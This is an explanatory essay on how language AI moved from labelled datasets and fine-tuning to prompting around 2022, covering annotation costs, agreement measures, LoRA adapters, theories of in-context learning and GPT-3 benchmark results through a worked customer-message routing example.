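# The shift from labelled data and fine-tuning to prompting in language AI around 2022

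## How did people build language systems before prompting, and what did the labels cost?

Prompting means describing a task to a language model in words when you use it, sometimes with a few worked examples. Since about 2022, it has become the usual way to start a new text-processing job, such as sorting emails or pulling names out of contracts. Before then, teams spent most of their effort collecting examples of the job done correctly, typically thousands of them, which they then used to train a model.

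A language model is a program that turns text into numbers and runs them through a long series of calculations to produce an output, such as the next word or a category. Those calculations are controlled by millions or billions of other numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are closer to the correct ones. For a task like sorting messages, somebody has to supply the correct answers, and text paired with those answers is called labelled data.

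By 2019 training usually had two stages, general pre-training and then fine-tuning for one task. Google's BERT is the standard example. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained the model on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked out 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals. This needed no labels, because the original text supplied the answers. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled data for the task. It changes all the weights, so every task needs its own copy of the model.

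### One project, from guidelines to relabelling

In 2019, a company might have wanted to send each customer message to one of eight departments, a common job at the time. Support agents usually sorted the messages by hand, and *AI-based Classification of Customer Support Tickets* (2024) describes how this delayed every later step. At Uber, which received hundreds of thousands of support tickets a day, agents had to find each ticket's type in a tree of thousands of types.

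The company starts by writing guidelines so that different annotators will label the same message the same way. The guidelines have to settle, for example, whether a customer's report that the app crashed while she was paying goes to technical support or billing. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend that the project's managers or experts first run a small pilot on deliberately difficult cases, because finding a gap in the guidelines later can mean redoing finished work. After the pilot, annotators label the messages in batches. The managers check each batch and, if it is poor, clarify the guidelines, retrain the annotators or send the batch back.

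More than one person labels each message. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) treats three people and a majority vote as the standard assumption for workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Having several people label the same message also lets the company measure whether its guidelines work, by counting how often they agree.

Raw agreement flatters, though, since two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information:

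| | A: statement | A: request | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total for A | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.70. Annotator A chose "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so if both had been guessing at those rates they would have matched on statements 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the time and on requests 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the time, or 0.54 altogether. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

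κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

So 70% agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Raw agreement is even more misleading when one category dominates. If 95% of messages belong to one department, two people guessing in that proportion will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

It is less clear how much agreement is enough. Many researchers aimed for a score of 0.8 and treated 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, but Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". High agreement also doesn't make the labels correct, since two annotators can share a mistake, and it isn't a good guide to how well a model will learn from them. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models coped well with very noisy labels if the disagreements were random, but badly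 with much cleaner labels if the disagreements followed a pattern.

To settle disputes, the company takes the majority label and hands three-way splits to an expert. Some statistical methods weight each annotator by estimated reliability, but almost nobody used them. Many teams skipped most of this procedure. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which described human annotation or checking. About half of the 314 reported agreement between annotators, 22% reported a pilot study and 18% reported any training for annotators. They rated quality management as subpar in 30% of them, even though the papers came from leading conferences. Widely used datasets also contained errors. By one estimate that Klie and colleagues cite, 23.9% of the examples in TACRED, a standard test of extracting relations from text, had wrong labels.

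The company then splits its labelled messages into 4,000 for training, 500 for tuning choices such as the size of each adjustment, and 500 held back for the final test. Next, it adds a classification layer to BERT. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every text, and its output at that position is a list of 768 numbers (in the smaller of the two original versions) that can represent the whole message. The new layer is a grid of 8 × 768 = 6,144 weights that turns the list into eight scores, one per department, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The new weights are learned from scratch, but the other 110 million start from their pre-trained values, which is why a few thousand examples can be enough.

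Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct department for each message. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 examples and made three passes over the data, which would mean 375 adjustments to the model for 4,000 messages. They said the computing for any result in their paper took an hour or less on a Cloud TPU, Google's specialised hardware, or a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor. The larger BERT sometimes trained badly on small datasets for no obvious reason, so they ran the training several times and kept the best run.

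*TaDaa* (2022) fine-tuned several models of this kind on 144,600 tickets to route them to support teams, and the best model ranked the right team first about 82% of the time. *COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) describes Uber's system, which used an older kind of neural network than BERT and picked the exact ticket type from thousands of possibilities about 66% of the time. In a controlled trial, agents who saw the system's top three suggestions handled tickets about 10% faster.

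Both systems learned from tickets that staff had already sorted or resolved (about 2.8 million in Uber's training set), so neither team had to buy labels. A company with no such archive, or with one sorted into the wrong categories, had to buy them.

Categories also change. Molino and colleagues found ticket types that had fallen out of use, and the model did much worse on rare types than on common ones. Suppose the invented company splits billing into refunds and invoices. Somebody has to reread every message labelled billing, because the old label doesn't show which new one applies. The classification layer needs a ninth row of weights, and the model needs retraining. *Intent Detection at Scale* (2023) describes a partial solution for firms that serve many clients, which somewhat resembles prompting. A single model takes both the ticket and a list of the client's relevant categories as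 input.

### What the labels cost

For illustration, if the company buys three judgements on each of its 5,000 messages at $0.10 a judgement, it pays $1,500 for 15,000 judgements.

Ten cents is a plausible price, but real prices vary widely. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists worker payments in its *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* documentation. They start at $0.012 for a text classification task, and the options on either side of ten cents are $0.072 and $0.120. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* puts the cost of labelling 1,000 tweets, with three workers on each, at $124, so 5,000 would cost $620. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports paying £0.41, including platform fees, for three crowd workers to label each example, which would come to £2,050 for 5,000. Harder judgements cost more. *Distill or Annotate?* (2023) calculates a cost of $0.364 per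 tweet for two people to each decide what stance it took towards a claim.

All these sums would be higher if some of the labels were unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowd workers' labels cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers discarded the labels from unreliable workers, whom they still had to pay, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. With the same proportion of waste, the routing company's labels would cost about $3,400 instead of $1,500.

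The bigger omission from the $1,500 is pay for the staff who wrote the guidelines, ran the pilot, answered annotators' questions and broke ties, all of whom earn more than crowd workers. Klie labelled the 591 papers alone because the scheme needed an expert, and the work took over 100 hours. When a pilot shows that two departments overlap, the team changes the guidelines and discards some of the labels.

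Labelling also takes time. At ten seconds a judgement, 15,000 judgements take about 42 hours of work. At 45 seconds, which seems more realistic for a rambling complaint, they take nearly 190. A crowd can finish sooner by sharing the work. The sentiment project had its crowd labels within two days per study, while student annotators working for course credit needed several weeks. But the company can't test its idea until the labels arrive, so it has to pay for them even if the idea turns out to be bad.

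A company can manage this for one steady stream of messages, but it becomes a burden when the company has twenty such ideas or a task needs far more data. The training sets in GLUE, the collection of language tasks on which Devlin and colleagues tested BERT, ranged from 2,500 examples to 392,000. At the routing company's thirty cents an example, labelling the largest would cost about $118,000.

### Attempts to get by with fewer labels

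Researchers had worked for years on reducing the labelling needed. One approach, active learning, tries to choose the most useful examples to label. The company labels a few hundred messages, trains a model, and runs it on the rest. It then sends annotators the messages on which the model is least certain, perhaps those where billing and technical support each get a probability near one half, and repeats the process. *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (Jacobs, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues, 2021) tested this with BERT on two datasets and found that choosing uncertain examples beat choosing at random. The further refinements it proposed did not improve the results. *Fine-tuning BERT for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding via Active Learning* (2020) also found that active learning gave better results with little data and made training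 more stable. People still had to read and label the selected examples.

Amazon sold a related service, in which a model trained on human labels took over part of the labelling. It advertised savings of up to 70%, but that was the vendor's maximum, and a typical customer may have saved less.

Weak supervision goes further and replaces most individual labels with rules. The best-known system is Snorkel, from Stanford. Its users write labelling functions, short pieces of code that each look at an example and either vote for a label or abstain. For the routing company, one function might vote for billing whenever the word "refund" appears, and another might vote for technical support when the message contains an error code. These rules are crude and contradict one another, so the system estimates how reliable each one is from how the rules agree and disagree, with no correct answers to check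 against (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017, *Snorkel*). It combines the votes into a probability for each label and trains an ordinary model on the result. That model can then handle messages that no rule covers.

Ratner and colleagues tested this on biomedical researchers at a workshop. The task was to find mentions of married couples in news articles, and participants got a day of teaching, including two and a half hours to write their functions. Ratner's team compared the results with those of models each trained on seven hours of crowd labelling, or roughly 2,500 labels at ten seconds each. They were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers it finds. Snorkel users averaged 0.30 and the hand-labelled models 0.21. Eight of the fourteen participants matched or beat hand labelling.

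That is a real saving, although you would not want to deploy a model with either score. With more work, the Snorkel team itself reached 0.54 on the same task, level with a model trained on the full hand-labelled set. On the other tasks that allowed a comparison, Snorkel scored somewhat lower. It still needed a small labelled set for development and another for testing, and someone who could program and understood the subject. When the departments changed, though, the company could edit a few rules and run them again.

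### Adapters

Besides labels, fine-tuning required a complete copy of the model for each task, and the models were growing. A saved copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned versions would fill 35 terabytes.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. Much of a model consists of large grids of weights, or matrices. Suppose one matrix, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA instead adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to W. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but together they have only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, and only those change in training. *Bayesian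 Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses these same dimensions as its example. The 8 is the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated the change to W can be.

B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model. After training, the team can add the product to W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

Hu and colleagues mostly found no loss of accuracy from training 0.4% as many numbers. On GLUE, a BERT-like model called RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the storage needed per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so the original and a hundred adapted versions fit in about 354 gigabytes. This made it much cheaper to own many specialised models, but each one still needed its own labelled data.

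### The case against a dataset for every task

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) objected to that requirement. They wrote that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. They acknowledged that it performed strongly on many benchmarks, but gave three reasons for wanting to do without it.

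"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" objected on practical grounds that useful language tasks vary widely, from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story, and each new one needs a new dataset. A company with a million messages to route can spread the $1,500 labelling cost across them, but for someone with 300 messages to sort once, labelling thousands of examples makes no sense.

They also worried about spurious patterns. A large model trained on narrow data can learn to rely on any pattern that happens to predict the label in that data. Suppose the routing company collected its messages during a month when the Android app kept crashing. The model may learn that "Android" means technical support, and misroute Android users' billing questions. The test won't reveal this, because the 500 test messages come from the same month. Brown and colleagues cite evidence that, for this sort of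 reason, benchmark scores overstate how well fine-tuned models do the underlying task.

The remaining objection to fine-tuning was that a person can do most language tasks tolerably well after a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples. The routing company's experience shows why this objection has force, even though plenty of good machines work nothing like people. The company wrote instructions clear enough for strangers on the internet to sort its messages, but the model couldn't follow them, so the company paid those strangers to make 15,000 judgements to train it on.

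## How can a model do a task from a prompt without being trained on it?

The language models that people prompt are trained to continue text. Given a passage, such a model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a longer answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so whoever writes the prompt has some control over what the model produces.

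The Gradient's *Prompting* gives the example of adding "It was" to the film review "No reason to watch". A good language model should give "terrible" a higher probability than "great" as the next word, because people who write "No reason to watch" tend to follow it with something negative. You can therefore classify the review as positive or negative by comparing the two probabilities, without any labelled reviews.

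The routing company can do the same with its customer messages. It writes:

> Sort the customer's message into one of these departments: billing, technical, delivery, returns, accounts, sales, complaints, other.
>
> Message: The app crashed while I was paying.
>
> Department:

The natural continuation is the name of a department. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.42, "technical" 0.21 and the other six names a total of 0.07. The remaining 0.30 goes to tokens that aren't on the list, such as "payments" or "the". The company ignores those tokens and divides each department's probability by 0.70, the total for the eight names, which gives billing 0.60 and technical 0.30.

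That is the wrong answer if the company's guidelines send crashes to technical support. But the company can put the guideline in the prompt: "A fault in the app goes to technical, even if it happens during payment." The probabilities might then change like this:

| Next token | Without the rule | Share of the eight names | With the rule | Share of the eight names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
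| technical | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| the other six names | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| anything else | 0.30 | – | 0.25 | – |

The model's weights are the same in both cases. Only the text going in is different.

Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, named the two parts of this arrangement. A pattern turns an input into a piece of text with one blank in it. A verbalizer assigns a word from the model's vocabulary to each label. Here the pattern is all the text around the customer's message, and the verbalizer pairs the technical support department with the token "technical". If s(l) is the model's raw score for the word that stands for label l, the probability of that label is

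p(l) = exp(s(l)) / Σ exp(s(l′))

where the sum runs over the eight labels. This gives the same result as dividing by 0.70.

Prompting also needs no new weights. To get eight scores out of BERT, the company had to add a layer of 6,144 weights and train them on labelled messages. A language model can already score "billing", because it learned to score every token in its vocabulary during pre-training. The company can add a ninth department by adding its name to the prompt.

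Models from 2019 could already do this to some extent. Schick and Schütze used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to sort news stories into four categories. They put a pattern such as "Category:" and a blank in front of each story, and the model filled in the blank. With no training on the task, it chose the right category 69.5% of the time with the average pattern and 79.4% with the best one. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten labelled stories, the same model scored 25%, no better than guessing.

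Label words can also cause problems. The Gradient reports that GPT-3, given "N/A" in place of a review, assigned "positive" a higher probability than "negative", when the two should have been equal. Synonyms such as "computer" and "PC" can split the probability of a single answer between them. Researchers adjust the scores to correct for these problems. Many users now skip comparing label words and let the model write out its answer, which it generates from the same probabilities.

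### Adding examples

The prompt above is zero-shot, meaning that it contains no worked examples. For a few-shot prompt, the company puts some between the instruction and the new message:

> Message: You charged me twice in March. Department: billing
>
> Message: The login page is blank. Department: technical
>
> Message: The tracking page shows my parcel as delivered, but it isn't here. Department: delivery
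>
> Message: The app crashed while I was paying. Department:

Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted in the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. Later models accept hundreds or thousands of examples. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" when examples in the prompt improve a model's answers without changing its weights.

A few examples are often a poor way to explain a task, though. Schick and Schütze imagine three restaurant reviews. The first praises a pizza and is labelled X. The second complains that better sushi is available for half the price and is labelled Y. The third, which is unlabelled, calls a pizza average and not worth the price. Its label should be X if the labels stand for the type of food, but Y if they record whether the review mentions prices. A one-sentence description of the task would make clear which is meant,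 while it might take many labelled reviews to do the same.

### What the company stores and pays for

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) writes prompting as

y ~ p(y | P, x; θ)

The model draws its answer y from a distribution that depends on the prompt P, the new input x and the weights θ. Fine-tuning changes θ and prompting changes P.

So a company that fine-tunes stores the task in the model's weights. It pays for the labels and training at the start, and each call then processes only the customer's message. A company that prompts writes the task into the prompt and pays to process that text on every call. If the instructions and examples come to 400 tokens and the company routes a million messages, it pays to process 400 million tokens of repeated text, usually with a much larger model than BERT. Some providers discount text that repeats from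 call to call, but they still charge for it.

The model also retains nothing between calls, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares to a loss of long-term memory. If an employee corrects a misrouted message, the correction does not affect the next call unless somebody edits the prompt. But undoing a bad edit takes seconds, and one copy of the model can serve all the company's tasks.

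### Does the model recognise the task or learn it?

None of this explains why the probability moves to the *right* department. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or recognised tasks from pre-training. If a model only needs to recognise a task, it may not need labelled examples at all.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued for recognition. Text on the internet comes in documents that stick to a subject and a form. A biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what sort of document it is in. Now take the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". On this account, the examples tell the model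 which hidden theme, or concept, it is dealing with, and its knowledge of Marie Curie does the rest. The formula is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model averages the predictions of all the concepts, each weighted by how probable the prompt makes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two concepts, nationality and occupation, and that they start out equally likely. "Polish" has a probability of 0.90 under nationality and 0.05 under occupation, so with no examples the average is 0.475. If each example is ten times as probable under nationality, two examples raise the odds of nationality to 100 to 1, and the probability of "Polish" rises to about 0.89. The weight on the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so a handful can be enough.

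However, prompts don't look like normal documents. A biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for example. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the model's predictions still become as good as possible as examples accumulate, provided that each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. One of the assumptions is that the concept was in the pre-training data.

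They tested this on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. With 64 examples in the prompt and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, accuracy rose from 60% for a small model to 85% for the largest. When they drew the prompts from five concepts that weren't used to generate that text, in-context learning failed.

The theory that in-context learning is Bayesian inference may be too simple for real models. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports one argument that the two are consistent and another that they aren't. The argument against is that language models violated the martingale property, which is roughly that a Bayesian's predictions shouldn't drift on average when the next example comes from those same predictions.

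### Random and flipped labels

If examples only identify the task, it shouldn't matter much whether their labels are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the correct label in every example with one drawn at random. They used six language models, each with two ways of scoring answers, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in each prompt.

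It made little difference. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average fall of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The largest fall was almost 14 points, for one model on a dataset of financial news.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the input texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the ordinary scoring method. When the researchers stopped pairing inputs with labels, the examples were about as useful as none, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, what the possible labels are and how to lay out an answer, so the routing company could apparently have picked each example's label at random from its eight options.

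In a harder test, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead of randomising them, so that every positive review in the prompt was marked negative and vice versa. They used six tasks with two possible labels each. A model would keep scoring well on the true labels if it ignored the examples, but would score below 50% if it followed them.

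Reversing the labels in the prompt barely changed small models' accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. The original GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing. Since GPT-3 was the largest model Min and colleagues tested, their result conflicts less with this one than it first seems to.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so a model could do the task only by learning from the examples. Small models did much worse than with real labels, and large ones only slightly worse. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored near chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

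Instruction tuning, in which a developer trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, had mixed effects. It made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from a prompt, by 9.6 points for the smallest version. But it made the models worse at following reversed labels. Answers were scored against the normal labels, so a model that followed the reversed ones would score below chance. The best untuned model scored 31%, while no tuned model scored below chance. The tuning seems to have made the models rely more on what "positive" normally means.

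Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagreed with both groups. They measured the probability a model gave to the correct label, as well as whether that label ranked first. By this measure, random labels nearly always did harm if the model could do the task at all. For the largest model they tested, LLaMa-2 with 70 billion weights, random labels on film reviews lowered the average log probability of the correct label by 0.51, equivalent to cutting the probability by about 40%. The correct label can still rank first after a drop that large. They add that the effect grows with the number of examples, and that Min and colleagues had used no more than 16.

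Their best experiment used private messages between two of the researchers, and the task was to identify who wrote each one. These messages could not have been in any model's pre-training data, yet all but one of the models tested used the examples to do better than chance, and larger models did better. So models can learn something new from a prompt. But with reversed labels, the models' confidence levelled off below its usual value however many examples they were given, and telling them about the reversal didn't close the gap. Kossen and colleagues therefore reject the claim that large models can fully override what they learned in pre-training. Their disagreement with Wei and colleagues may be partly over the word "override", because a model can give the reversed answer most of the time and still be less confident in it than usual.

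### Copying circuits

Other researchers looked inside the models. Nearly all language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to draw on information from earlier tokens when processing each token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a pair of heads that work together to copy earlier text. One head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The other, called an induction head, uses those records to find earlier places where the current token appeared, and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. For example, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B becomes more likely when A appears again.

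The opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it mentions "Mrs Potter". A model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the third "Mrs", so it does worse when the next word is "Potter".

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. It then rose abruptly to about 0.4, which corresponds to giving the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Models with only one layer can't form induction heads, and they showed no such jump until the researchers changed their design to make these heads possible. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling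 the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

For large models, the evidence was only a correlation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has since extended the disabling test to models somewhat bigger than those tested earlier. With their induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did far worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

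Copying would explain some of the odd results with labels. In the company's few-shot prompt, "Department:" appears three times before the final blank, each time followed by a department's name. An induction head would raise the probability of all three names, whether or not they were on the right messages. To choose between them, the model needs to match more than identical text. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads match things that are alike but not identical, so a new complaint about a double charge would raise the probability of the label given to an earlier one. They found examples of heads that behave like this, but not proof that such heads are mainly responsible for how large models do tasks from a prompt.

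### A likeness to gradient descent

Models are ordinarily trained by gradient descent, which changes their weights in small steps to reduce the error. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that a transformer does something equivalent while it processes a prompt, without changing its stored weights.

The idea is easiest to follow with numbers in place of text. Suppose that the prompt holds N pairs of x and y, and that the job is to find a W for which y = Wx. Starting from W = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

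ΔW = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

so the prediction for a new x is (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx). This is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one, and an attention head can calculate exactly that. Take the examples x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, a new x of 3 and a step size of 0.4. The prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified attention layer can carry out such a step. When they trained one on many problems of this type, it performed identically to gradient descent. They expected their result to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

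Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that the equivalence between learning from a prompt and gradient descent applies to language models. The toy model had trained only on the kind of problem it was tested on, while a language model trains on ordinary text. At the size of LLaMa-7B, the construction needs some grids of weights to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real model's grids have far fewer. Standard gradient descent on a batch of examples also gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, while a prompted model's output can change with their order. When Shen and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on LLaMa-7B, the two changed its output in different ways. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis, but their evidence seems to weigh against it for language models.

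### Both can happen

More recent work suggests that recognition and learning are separate processes, and that a model can have both. In the clearest experiment, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of a fixed set of rules, and each rule set the probability of the next symbol based on the current one.

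If the set of rules was small, the model memorised them. It used the start of a sequence to identify the rule and then applied it, much as Xie and colleagues describe, but it failed on sequences with new rules. If the set was large enough, the model formed an induction head, which counted what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. This worked just as well for rules it had not seen in training. For sets of intermediate size, the model learned the general method first and later shifted towards memorising. Recognising a memorised rule takes less text to make a good prediction, but it works only for rules the model has stored.

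Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, found a similar division in nine models with up to 13 billion weights. Kim copied internal activity from one run of a model into another. Copying it at one place transferred the type of task every time, and copying it at a different place transferred the particular pairings of inputs and outputs 62% of the time. As *AudioICL-Bench* (2026) summarises the two processes, recognition needs few examples and soon stops improving, while learning appears in larger models and keeps improving as examples are added.

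All of these models are small by current standards, so applying the results to the best models of 2026 takes some extrapolation. The direction of the results is at least consistent with the flipped-label experiments, in which greater size allowed a model to learn from its examples.

### When an instruction can replace labels

The routing company's categories are ordinary, and many people complain about bills and crashes online. Examples would mainly give the model the departments' names and the form of the answer, and an instruction can supply both. Min and colleagues suspected that instructions and examples play largely the same role. The company can therefore do without its 4,000 training labels, though it still needs some labelled messages to check the results.

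A model can also follow an instruction for a task it has never seen if the parts of the task are familiar. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) argues, within the Bayesian account, that a model can't select a task that had zero probability in pre-training, but may be able to combine several tasks it has learned. Perhaps no document has ever said to send late refunds to billing unless the customer threatens to sue. The model can still follow this rule because it can recognise a late refund and a threat to sue.

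But suppose the company wants to know which customers will cancel within a month, and the signs are specific to its product. Nobody there can describe those signs, so nobody can write the instruction. The information exists only in past messages paired with what those customers did, so the model has to learn from these labelled examples, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

Labels that contradict their usual meaning also cause problems. If "accounts" is the team that handles parcels, the model's ordinary understanding of the word will conflict with the company's examples. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels such as A and B faster than reversed ones, so the company would probably do better to call the department "team A" in the prompt and describe what the team does.

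## What improved between 2020 and 2022 that made prompting good enough?

Prompting worked in 2019, but rarely well enough to use. That year OpenAI released GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained to predict 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 on tasks that normally required a labelled dataset.

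GPT-2 was tested on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions such as who wrote *On the Origin of Species*. The researchers put some questions and answers in the prompt to show that answers should be short, and GPT-2 got 4.1% right. Alec Radford, one of the researchers, tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right. Systems that could search for documents scored between 30% and 50%.

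Radford and colleagues got GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one. The prompt helped: GPT-2 averaged 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 15.0 without it. But three sentences picked at random from the article averaged 21.0. GPT-2 did better on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. It scored 55 on F1 (out of 100), matching or beating three of the four original baselines, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. But a system built on BERT was already close to the human score of 89. Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice.

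### A hundred times more weights

GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 and over a hundred times as many weights, and it trained on far more text. Brown and colleagues tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as helped. These are some of the scores, in per cent or F1:

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
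| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC (student–teacher dialogue) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

In the first two rows, the fine-tuned models, like GPT-3, had to answer without looking anything up. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the best of them with no examples in its prompt. With one example, it matched a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, compared with 4.1% for GPT-2.

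GPT-3 did badly on the exam questions in RACE, and examples in the prompt barely helped. It also struggled to compare two pieces of text. ANLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, using cases chosen because earlier models got them wrong. All the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance on it, but in the third of its three rounds, the full model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, and chance is 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, and none worked well. They suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparisons because it reads only from left to right, whereas BERT can use the words on both sides of each token.

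SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, combines eight tasks. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per prompt. The larger version of BERT, fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. So in 2020 a prompted model could match a fine-tuned model from two years earlier, but it was 17 points behind the best one. For most of the tasks, the experiment used far more than 32 labelled examples in total, because Brown and colleagues drew a new set of 32 from the training data for every question.

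### Small models trained on prompts

Within months of GPT-3's release, Schick and Schütze beat its SuperGLUE score with a model about 1/785 of its size. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), they used a method they call pattern-exploiting training (PET) to train ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 223 million weights, on 32 labelled examples per task. GPT-3 had been given the same number of examples in each prompt, but was not trained on them.

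Suppose the routing company has 32 labelled messages and 20,000 unlabelled ones. It writes several patterns and, for each one, fine-tunes three copies of the model on the labelled messages to fill the blank with the right department. All the copies then assign probabilities to the departments for each unlabelled message, and the company combines their predictions. It trains an ordinary classifier on the combined predictions, and this classifier needs no prompt. Its accuracy comes partly from the 32 labels and partly from what the model learned in pre-training, which the patterns help it use.

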